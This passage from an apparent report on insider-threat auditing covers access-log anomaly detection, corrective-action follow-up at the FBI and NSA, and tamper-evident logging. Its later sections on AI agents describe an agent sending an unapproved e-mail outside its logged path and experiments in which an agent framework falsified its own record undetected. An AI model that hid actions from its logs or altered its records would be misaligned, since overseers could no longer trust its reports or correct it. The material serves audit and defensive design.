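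Even at 0.85, about 15 per cent of an insider's normal days would look more suspicious than a day of misconduct. If the insider had 200 normal days, an auditor would have to check about 30 of them before reaching the day of misconduct.

Results look better for Audit-LLM, a system in which several language models work together. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, reports that it was 93 to 96 per cent accurate on three simulated datasets, but accuracy is a poor guide to how many alerts would be true. The survey also reports that language models cannot take in long logs all at once, can give contradictory answers, and cost too much to run in real time.

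### How far simulated results carry over

Hospitals and companies seldom share real audit logs because of privacy and liability concerns, so researchers use simulated ones. Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, note that tests on real logs are rare, and they tested their own detector on artificial hospital data. One advantage of simulated logs is that the researcher knows exactly which entries are improper.

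They also tend to contain far more misuse than a real log probably would. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, simulated 500 sessions of hospital staff opening records, 99 of them improper. Simple rules caught all 99, and about 85 per cent of their alerts were true, which means they wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the proper sessions. At the same rates, the log of 100,000 would produce about 4,400 false alerts along with the 20 true ones.

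*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used a lower share, making 1 per cent of its entries improper. The following table applies the same imaginary detector, which catches 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 per cent of proper accesses, to different sets of data:

| Data | Share improper | Share of alerts that would be true |
|---|---|---|
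| Hoang: simulated hospital sessions | 20% | 96% |
| Menon and colleagues: labelled hospital accesses | 12.5% | 93% |
| Flynt: simulated company records | 3.7% | 77% |
| *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*: simulated system logs | 1% | 48% |
| Invented log of 100,000 accesses | 0.02% | 1.8% |

Nobody knows what share of accesses are misuse in most hospitals, and 0.02 per cent is only an assumption. Even so, a detector's published results are of little use to a hospital until someone recalculates them for a realistic share.

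Simulated insiders also do only what their designers thought of, and correcting for the base rate does not fix this. Flynt cites a comparison in which existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but only 0.83 on a newer simulation with more varied attacks. F1 combines the share of misuse caught with the share of alerts that are true. Since scores fell that much between two simulations, they could fall further on real logs. Simulations are a reasonable way to compare detectors and find mistakes such as blaming the victim, but an organisation should measure false alarms on its own log before relying on a detector.

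### When the job explains the access

Some misuse is easy to spot because it involves unusually many records. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, describes a case in which someone used a hospital employee's login to view information on more than 763,000 patients between late 2009 and July 2011. The employee's colleagues in the emergency room normally accessed about 12,100 records. Counting the records viewed under each login would have exposed this misuse, but not the misuse of a few records by a colleague whose total was normal.

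Suppose Roy, the nurse who works with Dr Lind, sells a newspaper the details of one patient every few months. She takes the details only from charts she has to open for her work, and she opens those charts no more often than she needs to.

A random sample might include one of these accesses, but the reviewer would pass it because it shows a nurse opening her own patient's chart. In the sampling formula, *r* is zero, so even checking the whole log would not help. Rules about relatives and neighbours would not flag her. Explanation-based auditing would find the appointment with Dr Lind and remove the access from the reviewer's list.

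A detector trained on officers' labels would do no better, because officers can label only the violations they recognise. They would have marked accesses like Roy's as proper, and the detector would have learned to pass them. A language model that compared her activity from day to day would find nothing unusual, since she opens the same charts whether or not she sells what she reads.

Auditors have a better chance of finding misuse if they start from the harm it caused. If the newspaper publishes stories about five patients, the auditors can list everyone who opened all five records before the stories appeared. In a large hospital, that might leave only the dozen people who work in Dr Lind's clinic. All of them would have had good reason to open the charts, so the auditors would need evidence from outside the log, such as payments from the newspaper, to tell which of them sold the details.

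## What happens after an audit finds a violation?

If the auditors proved that Roy had sold her patients' details, the hospital would still have to take away her access and tell the patients. It would also have to work out whether another nurse could do the same, because proving the violation wouldn't fix the weakness that allowed it.

### One finding, from discovery to closure

An ordinary violation shows the steps more clearly. In the invented agency's March log, Hale searched for 555-0163 three days after his approval for that number had expired. Suppose the search returned 22 calls, and he put them in a chart and emailed it to Dunne. In April the auditor confirms that no other approval covered the search, which makes it a violation.

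The agency should first contain the access by blocking further searches for the number and telling Hale and Dunne not to use the chart. It should also check the log for other searches made on expired approvals, since whatever allowed Hale's search has probably allowed others. Suspending Hale's account would be safer, but it would also stop his legitimate work, so the agency might do that only if it suspected the violation was deliberate.

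The investigator next has to decide whether Hale broke the rule by mistake or on purpose. Hale says he did not notice the date. The investigator can check whether the fraud case was still active, whether the system had warned him that the approval was ending, and whether he had made similar searches. If Pryce had refused to renew the approval on 6 March, Hale's explanation would be hard to believe. The search broke the rule either way, but the remedy differs because retraining does little about someone who knew the rule and ignored it.

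The agency then removes what Hale should not have obtained. It deletes the 22 calls and the chart from the case file and both mailboxes, but keeps the log entry as evidence. It cannot delete what Dunne remembers, so if the chart has already led her to another suspect, somebody has to decide whether she may follow that lead.

The agency's rules determine whom it must notify. It must report improper Section 702 searches to the surveillance court and Congress, and the written notices to the court are useful to auditors later. In 2022, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that, without a collection of old notices, FBI lawyers could not easily spot trends or tell whether anyone had reported a similar incident before. The FBI's auditors have received copies of all new notices since June 2025.

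Fixing the cause is often the slowest part. Hale's agency could remind staff to check dates, which is easy but relies on memory, or it could make the database reject expired approvals. The FBI has a similar choice over mistyped search terms and forgotten limiters, which caused about 50 of the 127 violations in the year from April 2024. Several witnesses suggested building the approval form into the search system, which could let the software copy the approved term and limits into the search. The FBI's main system is too old for this. The bureau plans to replace it but in 2025 had no precise date. Until then, its reviewers will probably keep finding the same mistakes one at a time.

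### The corrective-action record

Hale's agency needs a record that follows the fix until somebody has shown that it works:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Hale searched for 555-0163 on 10 March; approval ended 7 March |
| Cause | database does not check end dates |
| Action | refuse every search on an expired approval |
| Owner | Osei, database manager |
| Due date | 29 May |
| Test for completion | auditor tries an expired approval by every route; database refuses all |
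| Reported done | 27 May, by Osei |
| Retested | 10 June, by the auditor: search page refused, bulk upload accepted |
| Status | open again |
| Reason for delay | bulk upload runs on older software |
| New due date | 10 July |

Osei truthfully reported on 27 May that he had installed the block and that it worked on the page where he tried it. But the bulk upload was still open, and if the record had contained only one field for completion, the agency would have closed the finding that day. The record needs separate dates for "reported done", which is the owner's claim, and "retested", which means that someone else has tried to make the fix fail. The auditor should write the test before the owner starts work, so that nobody can fit it to what the owner builds.

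A software test does not show how people behave afterwards, so the auditor should repeat the reconciliation for later months and look for searches made under expired approvals. A month without such searches is good evidence only if some approvals expired while analysts were still working on the cases.

The FBI followed roughly this sequence with the filter that worked as an unrecorded search. The National Security Division assessed the rebuilt version before the FBI switched it back on. Public accounts, such as IBTimes UK's, do not make clear whether the surveillance court's reported March 2026 order to rebuild search filters covered that version. If it did, the court found a fix inadequate even though it had passed an independent retest.

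### The NSA's follow-up rules of 2006

The NSA inspector general attached formal follow-up rules to his September 2006 report on the telephone archive. Agency policy required him to monitor each recommendation until managers had completed it. Each had a status, an owner identified by post and a target date. Within 15 calendar days after that date, managers had to send a written status report with enough information to show that they had finished, or else give the reason for the delay. Applying the 15-day rule to the three recommendations gives these deadlines:

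| Recommendation | Owner | Status | Target date | Status report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out unauthorised data | a chief whose unit is blacked out | OPEN | 8 September 2006 | 23 September 2006 |
| Separate approving from searching | chief, Advanced Analysis Division | OPEN | 28 February 2007 | 15 March 2007 |
| Reconcile approvals with the log | programme manager | OPEN | 28 February 2007 | 15 March 2007 |

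Under these rules, a missed deadline should produce a document, so a delay cannot stay hidden as long as someone notices when the document is missing. But the managers whose work was in question supplied the report, and the rules did not require the inspector general to test the result. The director's 2009 account to the court did not mention the promised reconciliation, so the follow-up seems to have failed for the most important recommendation.

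The record also shows that changing a target date can hide a delay. Managers first expected to block the unauthorised data by 31 July 2006. By the time the report came out, one telephone company's data still needed a system upgrade, and the target had become 8 September. Finishing on that day would have counted as on time, although it was 39 days after the original estimate.

The inspector general's concern that approvals never expired was not a formal recommendation, so the process did not cover it. It had no owner, status or date, and nobody had to report to him on it.

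### Accepting a recommendation and doing something weaker

The NSA managers wrote that they "cannot implement the required corrective actions" to separate approval from searching. The report still records their response as "CONCUR" because the inspector general decided that the log reviews they offered instead met the intent of his recommendation.

He had asked for a preventive control, which would have stopped shift coordinators from searching for numbers they had approved themselves. He accepted a detective control instead, under which coordinators could still run those searches and a reviewer might notice later, once programmers had written the software. A count of responses would not have shown this change, because managers accepted all three recommendations.

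A substitute may be sensible when staff are short, but the record should show what the organisation gave up. The organisation could record the original recommendation alongside the substitute, the remaining risk, who accepted that risk and a date to reconsider. The NSA could then have reconsidered its substitute when it had more senior analysts.

The FBI was more open in 2025, when it declined to keep a record of denied requests for sensitive searches. When an agency refuses openly, Congress or a later auditor can take up the dispute.

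### Going back to test the fixes

The Justice Department's Inspector General did follow up on an earlier FBI scandal over national security letters, which let the FBI demand records, such as telephone or bank records, without a judge's approval. In March 2007 he reported that the bureau had often misused these letters, and in March 2008 he published a second review that assessed its corrective actions. The FBI had meanwhile inspected a sample of its own letters, but his staff re-examined some of the same files and found possible violations that the FBI's inspectors had missed. He concluded that the FBI had made significant progress but that it was too early to say whether the new measures would solve the problems.

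Re-examining the files tested how well the FBI could find its own violations, which a progress report from the bureau could not have done. The 2008 review also covered letters from 2006, but the FBI had issued those before the reforms began, so they could not show whether the reforms worked.

The Inspector General's October 2025 review was a weaker retest. His staff confirmed that the FBI had changed its forms, training and software, but relied on the National Security Division's judgement of whether individual searches were proper. He also warned that one year was too short to show that the improvement would last.

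The four recommendations made by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) now need following up themselves. The office still listed one as open on 28 February 2026. Under that recommendation, the FBI should assess the risks before letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve searches for Americans. The FBI had already decided not to let them do so for now, so the recommendation could stay open for years without anyone having failed to act.

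The Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding GAO and OIG Recommendations* (2026) gives little information about the others. It reports in detail only on recommendations from 2024 or earlier. For newer ones, it states only generally that the department was implementing them, waiting for the auditors to close them, or waiting to discuss further action, without specifying which applies to any of the four.

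### Penalties for improper searches

In June 2023, after members of Congress asked what happened to staff who broke the search rules, the FBI introduced escalating penalties. Suspected intentional or reckless misconduct goes to its Inspection Division. For anything less, FBI lawyers investigate and an Assistant Director decides whether the employee was negligent. The consequences depend on how many negligent incidents the employee has had in the previous 24 months:

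| Negligent incidents | Consequence |
|---|---|
| One | loses access until retrained, including one-to-one sessions with an FBI lawyer |
| Two | must also attend a National Security Division review, and needs a lawyer's approval for every search for two weeks to a year |
| Three | loses access while an Assistant Director reviews all of the employee's searches and decides whether to restore it |

Since July 2024, the FBI has also been able to penalise the person who approved an improper search. This is reasonable because reviewers can contribute to violations. In seven searches concerning the news media, the user had correctly marked the form as needing the Deputy Director's approval, but the FBI lawyer who reviewed the form did not remind the user to get that approval.

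The FBI decided more than 800 cases between 12 June 2023 and 18 November 2024 and found negligence in six. No employee had a second negligent incident. The FBI referred one employee to its Inspection Division over searches about journalists that the employee had wrongly marked as not sensitive.

Many of the searches the FBI excused involved slips such as typing errors, which partly explains the low figure. But the FBI also seems to define negligence broadly. One of the six employees had labelled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a reason. That sounds deliberate, yet the FBI treated it as negligence.

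The investigation before a penalty may deter staff more than the penalty itself. The FBI can suspend an employee's access while it decides a case, and some staff waited several months for a decision. Witnesses had heard colleagues call this "FISA jail", after the surveillance law. Someone who made a typing error may therefore suffer almost as much as someone who searched carelessly. The FBI has since introduced a fast track for people with three or fewer typing errors.

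Staff who fear an investigation also have a reason not to report their own mistakes. In the year when the National Security Division found 127 improper searches for Americans, three field offices reported another four themselves. Many staff probably never noticed their errors, so the small number of self-reports does not prove that anyone knew of a mistake and chose not to report it.

The Inspector General thought the penalties had probably improved compliance but could not measure by how much. He could say even less about the FBI's October 2023 requirement that heads of field offices hold compliance meetings at least twice a year. The results can affect their bonuses and promotions.

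### A trial of e-mail warnings

Better evidence that follow-up changes behaviour comes from the hospital whose monitoring system flagged 444 employees in 2018. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, by Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, compared the 219 employees who received an e-mail warning on the night of the access with the 225 who received nothing. The e-mail said that the hospital had identified the employee as opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. Nobody faced discipline until the trial ended.

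| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The warning reduced the share of repeat offenders by about 95 per cent. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and the hospital later confirmed that every access counted was a real violation. The speed of the warning may have mattered, since 88 of the 326 repeat accesses came within ten days of the first. An auditor who reviewed the log a month later could not have prevented those.

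Almost all the repeat accesses were to a record the employee had already opened. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a warning stops employees from reopening the same patient's record, which might be a relative's or a colleague's. It is much weaker evidence that a warning stops them from opening other patients' records. The unwarned group made 13 accesses to a different patient's record and the warned group made none, but the article does not give the number of employees responsible, so one person could have made all 13.

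The article has other limits. It covers one medical centre for seven months, and an employee flagged in late July had only days to offend again before the trial ended. It describes the warned employees as "randomly selected" but calls the trial nonrandomized, without explaining the discrepancy. Its methods section includes an unrelated sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs, presumably from another article. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patients' records. None of this is likely to account for the gap between 2 and 40 per cent, but another hospital should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the exact figures.

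The trial compared a warning only with doing nothing, so it cannot show whether suspension or retraining would work better. It would also have missed a warned employee who switched to a colleague's password. Roy's accesses looked proper, so they would never have triggered a warning.

### Measuring whether follow-up works

Organisations often report how many audit recommendations they have closed. The Department of Justice's *The Attorney General’s Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026) lists a 2024 information-security audit of the federal firearms agency among its older audits, with 8 of 12 recommendations closed. DOJ OIG listed only one of the 47 recommendations from an FBI information-security audit as open in February 2026. But these counts do not show how serious the open recommendations are. The department has withheld the text of the open FBI recommendation, so outsiders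 cannot tell whether it concerns missing paperwork or a serious security weakness, although the listing does not mark it as significant.

The age of open actions can show neglect that a closure rate hides. The Department of Justice still had an open recommendation from July 2015, on guidance to drug distributors about suspicious orders, which it planned to finish by the end of fiscal year 2026, in September. More than thirty other recommendations, made between 2020 and 2024, had the same target year. Because they differ so much in age and difficulty, the year looks more like a default than an estimate. Auditors should therefore count age from the original finding and record each change to the target date.

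A corrective action can stay open for a long time without being neglected. The federal prison service asked GAO in September 2025 to close a recommendation on staffing and was still waiting for an answer at the end of the year. Judging managers by how long their actions stay open also rewards easy fixes. Osei could have closed Hale's finding within a day by e-mailing a reminder to staff.

Repeat violations are a better measure of whether a fix worked, especially if the auditor counts those with the same cause. Of the 49 FBI searches that broke a rule requiring a lawyer's approval in the rule's first year, 23 took place in the first two months. The average then fell from more than eleven a month to fewer than three, which suggests that staff had learned the rule.

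The count can also fall because people are searching less. In September 2023, the FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for every batch job. Reviewers have found only two unjustified searches in batch jobs since then, compared with tens of thousands between 2019 and 2021. But the FBI approved only 29 batch jobs between September 2023 and May 2025, after approving 153 in nine months of 2022. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the same uncertainty about all FBI searches for information about Americans. According to the post, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, inferred that the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches, but worried that agents had become reluctant to run proper ones. Auditors should at least report repeat violations as a share of searches.

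The share of fixes that fail a retest is the most direct measure of whether fixes marked as done actually work. However, an organisation will record no failures if it never retests, and few if it only repeats the owner's own test. The share therefore needs to be reported with the number of fixes retested and a description of the tests. At Hale's agency, the retest of 10 June would count as a failure, but without it nobody would have known about the bulk upload.

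## How can a log be trusted when insiders can alter it?

Reconciliation, sampling and software detectors all rely on an accurate access log. But the administrators who run a system can often edit its log or switch it off. Suppose Osei, the database manager at Dunne's agency, also controls the log. Hale searched for 555-0163 on 10 March after his approval for that number had expired, and the auditor found the exception. If Osei had changed the number in that entry to 555-0177, for which Hale had a current approval, reconciliation would not have detected the exception.

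Osei could also have deleted the entry, or switched off logging before Hale searched. An auditor with a copy of the original log can find a changed or deleted entry by comparing the copy with the current log, but the comparison won't reveal a search that the system never recorded.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) observe that insiders with high-level access may want to act without being logged or to alter the log afterwards. They accept that preventing tampering may be impossible, but argue that a log should at least guarantee that someone can detect it.

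### Moving the log out of reach

The simplest remedy is for the database to send each entry to a store that another team runs as soon as the entry is created. Osei can then change only his own copy. Schneier and Kelsey say in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that a machine with a reliable, permanent connection to a trusted one needs nothing more elaborate to protect its past entries. If the database instead sends its entries once a night, Osei can edit the record of that day's searches before it is sent.

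Sending the log away also means trusting whoever receives it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for recording the work of AI agents, warns that people must still trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's domain. If Osei and the log team report to the same manager, that manager could tell both to change an entry.

Write-once storage, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout, makes a log harder for anyone to change because a system can add entries but not overwrite them. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion requires such hardware, because cryptography can only reveal it. Someone could still remove the disc or replace it with a false copy. Crosby and Wallach say in their conference slides that commercial "write only" appliances are secure only if they operate correctly, which an outside auditor may be unable to check.

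### Hash chains

Cryptography lets an auditor detect changes without trusting the people who store the log. It relies on a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value.

In a hash chain, the system combines each new log entry with the hash value before it. Crosby and Wallach give the formula:

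*C*ᵢ = H(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is the new entry, *C*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous value, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. Each value therefore depends on every entry so far.

A toy function is enough to show this. Start from 0. For each entry, multiply the previous value by 7, add the last three digits of the number searched, and keep only the last three digits of the result. The table applies this to three consecutive entries from the March log, before and after Osei changes Hale's number:

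| Account | Number searched | Original value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| rdunne | 555-0119 | 119 | 119 |
| thale | 555-0163, changed to 555-0177 | 996 | 010 |
| jpryce | 555-0188 | 160 | 258 |

For Hale's original entry, 119 × 7 + 163 is 996. After the change, 119 × 7 + 177 is 1,010, and keeping the last three digits gives 010. If Osei edits only the number, the entry no longer matches the stored value of 996. If he also replaces 996 with 010, the 160 stored beside Pryce's entry is no longer correct.

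Osei can get round this by recalculating every later value, which makes the log consistent again. But if the auditor wrote down the final value of 160 on 12 March, the 258 now in its place exposes the change. A hash chain is therefore of little use against an administrator unless someone outside his control keeps some of its values. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a system for authorising what AI agents do, likewise notes that only an outside copy of a recent value from the system's own chain would reveal that a privileged user had rewritten the whole table. An outside copy protects only the entries made before it, so Osei could still remove anything added since.

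With the toy function, Osei could even change Pryce's number to 555-0090 to bring the final value back to 160. A real hash function prevents this, and a real chain covers each entry's time, account and other details as well as the number.

Schneier and Kelsey's design also protects entries made between the auditor's visits. The logging machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its own hash and erases the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can calculate all the later ones. An attacker who takes over the logging machine finds only the current key and cannot recover earlier keys from it, so he cannot forge past entries. He can delete them, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion at its next check. The journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), makes the same claim for all entries generated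 before the takeover.

This works better against intruders than against administrators. Osei has controlled his machine from the beginning, so he could have saved every key before the machine erased it. *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), a mailing-list post by Travis H., quotes a message in which Kelsey acknowledged that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

### Merkle trees

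Checking one entry in a hash chain can mean reading a large part of the log. Crosby and Wallach calculate that, for a log of 80 million events, a chain would need an average of 40 million hashes to prove that the log contains a randomly chosen event. Their alternative uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs instead of one after another, and needed about 3 kilobytes for the same task.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the tree with four records. The system hashes each record to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄. It hashes the first two together to get *h*₁₂ and the other two to get *h*₃₄, then hashes those results together to get a single value, the tree head. A change to any record changes the head.

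An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the tree head and wants to confirm record 2. The log's operator supplies the record along with *h*₁ and *h*₃₄. The auditor hashes the record to get *h*₂, combines it with *h*₁ to get *h*₁₂, and combines that with *h*₃₄. If the result equals the tree head, the record is in the log unchanged.

That proof needed two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more. An auditor can therefore check one entry among 1,048,576 with 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

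A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains everything in an earlier version. Suppose the log grows from four records to eight. The new head is the hash of the old head joined to *h*₅₆₇₈, which covers the four new records. The operator supplies *h*₅₆₇₈, and the auditor combines it with his saved copy of the old head. If the operator had since changed record 2, the result would not match the new head. Other log sizes need more hashes, but Crosby and Wallach show that a proof needs at most twice as many hashes as the tree has levels, or about 40 for a million records.

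An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Both versions would pass every consistency proof, because each only adds to its own earlier entries. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the tree heads they receive, or that the operator publish each head where everyone can see it, such as in a newspaper. They also stress that somebody must check the heads, since an operator who knows nobody will check a head can tamper with the entries it covers.

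Their tree can also prove that the results of a search of the log are complete. If the system labels each entry with the account that made it and includes the labels in the hashes, an auditor who asks for all of Hale's searches can verify that the operator has left none out. The agency has to choose the labels when it sets up the log.

An unalterable log may conflict with a duty to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* deals with this by erasing the encrypted details of old entries but keeping their hashes, so an auditor can still verify the hash chain.

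### From web certificates to AI agents

The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system for logging the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the system is meant to let anyone audit both the companies that issue certificates and the logs themselves. In a 2021 draft of the same specification from the IETF, an internet standards body, a log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate. If the log later cannot prove that it contains the certificate, that failure is evidence against the log's operator.

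According to *Right to History* (February 2026), Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates. The paper proposes a similar log for the actions of AI agents, and says that nobody at the time had applied the approach to them at the operating-system level.

Among later proposals, *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of an agent's session with a trusted timestamp and adds it to a separate Merkle log for each customer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) stores evidence of its log's state on a blockchain, so that outsiders can check for changes without trusting the operator. Standards may soon require tamper-evident audit records for agents. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a draft from an IETF working group that would do so. The draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not its details, such as the recipient of an e-mail. A log with only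 those fields would be like one that recorded Dunne's searches without the numbers.

Current software for running agents lags behind these proposals. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log that the framework wrote, and the other thirteen had no such log. Language models made this assessment by reading the source code. Two models from different companies agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks, and neither gave any framework a full pass, but no person checked this particular result.

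### Proving facts about secret searches

An outside auditor who verifies a log may have to read it, which is a problem if the searches are secret. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to prove some facts about secret accesses without revealing them. The paper applies this method to American court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. Courts often keep these orders secret so that suspects don't learn of the investigation.

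In one design, the judge, the law-enforcement agency and the company each post cryptographic commitments to a public ledger that nobody can edit. A commitment hides a piece of information that its author can reveal later but cannot change. The prototype makes one by adding a random string to the information and hashing the result. Without the random string, anyone could uncover a hidden telephone number by hashing every possible number until one matched.

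The agency also posts a zero-knowledge argument, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. It might prove that the e-mail address in the agency's request matches the one in the judge's order.

Dunne's agency could use this to reconcile searches with approvals. Pryce would post a commitment to the number he approved, and the database would post a commitment to the number Dunne searched, with an argument that the two numbers are equal. Outsiders could verify the match without learning the number. If revealing which approval matched which search was too sensitive, the argument could show only that the number searched matched one of the last thousand approvals.

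Frankle and colleagues also wanted to publish totals without exposing any court's figures, so they used secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from data they keep secret from each other. A judge who issued five orders might split the number into 83 and −78 and give one part to each of two other courts. Neither part reveals the five, but each court can add up the parts it receives from all the judges, and the courts' sums combine to give the true total. The design uses 12 courts of appeals, and even 11 of them together would learn nothing about an individual judge's figure.

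The prototype's measurements were:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of one argument, excluding the commitments | 287 bytes |
| Verifying that two commitments match | a few milliseconds |
| Verifying a match with one of 1,000 commitments | up to 338 milliseconds |
| Creating an argument | a few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | under 20 seconds |

Harder questions, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes to answer in the larger tests. That would be acceptable for a report published once or twice a year. But the researchers used random numbers and simulated all the courts on one computer, so the tests did not include slow networks or careless staff. In August 2018, MIT News reported that the team was exploring a prototype for real use with particular federal judges.

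The design also depends on keeping secret the random values used to set up the arguments. Anyone who learned them could prove false statements, so the researchers suggest that several respected institutions generate the values together. They acknowledge that technology alone cannot make people record their actions in the ledger. If an agency and a company colluded and posted nothing, the ledger would show no violation. The researchers leave that case to the courts, where a judge could ask for the ledger entries when the agency offered the data as evidence.

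### Events that never reach the log

Hash chains, Merkle trees and commitments protect only events that have been recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal because it cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

Zhao gives a short proof that sealing a log cannot show that it is complete. The proof compares two versions of the same month. In one, an AI agent sends two e-mails, both approved by a person. In the other, it also sends a third that nobody approved, and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, including its hashes and signatures. No test that reads only the log can tell the two versions apart, so a valid log cannot show that a person approved every e-mail the agent sent.

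Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three e-mails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which all outgoing messages must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor needs another record to find out which happened, but would not have known about the fourth e-mail without the gateway's record.

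Dai and colleagues tested the same problem on real software. They gave an agent framework a hash chain and made it falsify its record as it ran, leaving out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified every time. They also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used framework, failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs because it rejected the replies containing them and saved neither the replies nor the rejections.

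Keeping a second log outside the framework worked much better. The researchers logged the messages passing between the framework and the model, then compared this log with the framework's own. In one test, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. Among language models that raised few false alarms, the best detected only about half the changes when it read altered records without the second log.

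### Recording the access before releasing the data

A second log helps only if no one can get access without being recorded in it. Certificate Transparency is designed to make issuers log their certificates by making unlogged ones useless. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers eventually to reject any certificate missing from the logs, which would leave issuers little choice but to log every certificate they issue.

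An organisation can do something similar with data by encrypting it and giving the decryption keys to a separate key service. At Dunne's agency, a search could then work like this:

1. The database sends the service Dunne's account, the number and the approval.
2. The service checks the approval.
3. The service sends an entry to a log that a third team runs, and waits for a signed receipt.
4. After receiving the receipt, the service decrypts the matching records and returns them.
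5. The service adds a second entry with the number of records returned.

The service has to log the search before it returns the records. If it returned the records first, Osei could disconnect the log after Dunne received them and before the service recorded the search. Logging first may leave an entry for a search that then failed, but the missing second entry would show this. In Frankle and colleagues' system, the company likewise checks that the agency's commitment is on the ledger, then posts its own, and only then hands over the data.

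The main drawback is that nobody can search while the log is broken. An investigative agency might accept a few hours' delay, but a hospital would probably need a break-glass route that stored entries locally and sent them later, giving an administrator some time to delete them.

The service should also decrypt the records itself or use a different key for each small group of records. If it gave Dunne a key to the whole archive, the log would show one request however many records she then read. These measures help less with model weights, because someone who needs to run a model has to load all of its weights.

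Even with a well-designed service, the auditor has to trust, among other things, that no unencrypted backup or forgotten key lets someone bypass it, as NSA analysts unknowingly bypassed the controls on the agency's telephone archive. An auditor can look for such routes by comparing how much data the storage system sent out with how much the service logged, but this would miss a copy kept outside that system.

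The auditor must also trust the people who run the key service, since they could decrypt records without logging anything. The agency could reduce this risk by splitting each key into two parts, as the judges split their totals. The key service would hold one part, and the log team's server would release the other only after storing the entry. Neither team could then read the records alone, though both together still could.

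## Who are the insiders at an AI developer, and what have they done?

An AI developer's insiders are its researchers and engineers, the contractors and outside testers who hold accounts on its systems, and the AI agents that work there. Many of them can reach model weights, unreleased models, training code or users' conversations. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a think-tank guide for AI companies, warn that insiders could misuse, steal or maliciously modify a model. Insiders could also read conversations or carry away research methods:

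| Act | Example | What the access log might show |
|---|---|---|
| Copy weights | an engineer saves a checkpoint to a private drive | a permitted read of the checkpoint |
| Alter a model or its instructions | an employee rewrites the text that tells a chatbot how to behave | an edit to a file the employee may change |
| Use an unreleased model for private ends | a tester has the model look for flaws in a rival's website | ordinary requests to the model |
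| Read users' conversations | a support worker looks up a former partner | a lookup like the rest of the day's work |
| Carry away methods | a researcher explains a training technique to a future employer | nothing |

An unreleased model can be worth misusing because it is more capable than anything outsiders have. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack the usual safety filters, to test what a model could do if misused. A tester may type the same request for help with a cyberattack as an employee who wants to carry one out, so an auditor would need the test plan to tell them apart.

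Someone who tampers with training data or training code may affect later models as well as the current one. Delaney and colleagues warn that such sabotage could compound over time and be hard to detect.

### Why ordinary work hides misuse

An engineer trying to find out why a training run has slowed down may read code that three other teams wrote, load several old checkpoints and copy settings into her own notes. Nobody could have approved each step in advance, because she did not know she would need it. Hospitals cannot approve every look at a patient's chart in advance either, but they can often explain one afterwards by finding an appointment. Research leaves fewer records that could explain an access. Looking at other people's work out of curiosity is also part of a researcher's job, whereas opening a chart out of curiosity would be misconduct in a hospital.

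Developers train and test models on clusters, large groups of computers that many teams share. A job that copies a checkpoint reads the same data as a legitimate test. If every researcher may run jobs on any checkpoint, an auditor can't identify a researcher who copied one by comparing the log with a list of permitted readers, because every researcher is on the list.

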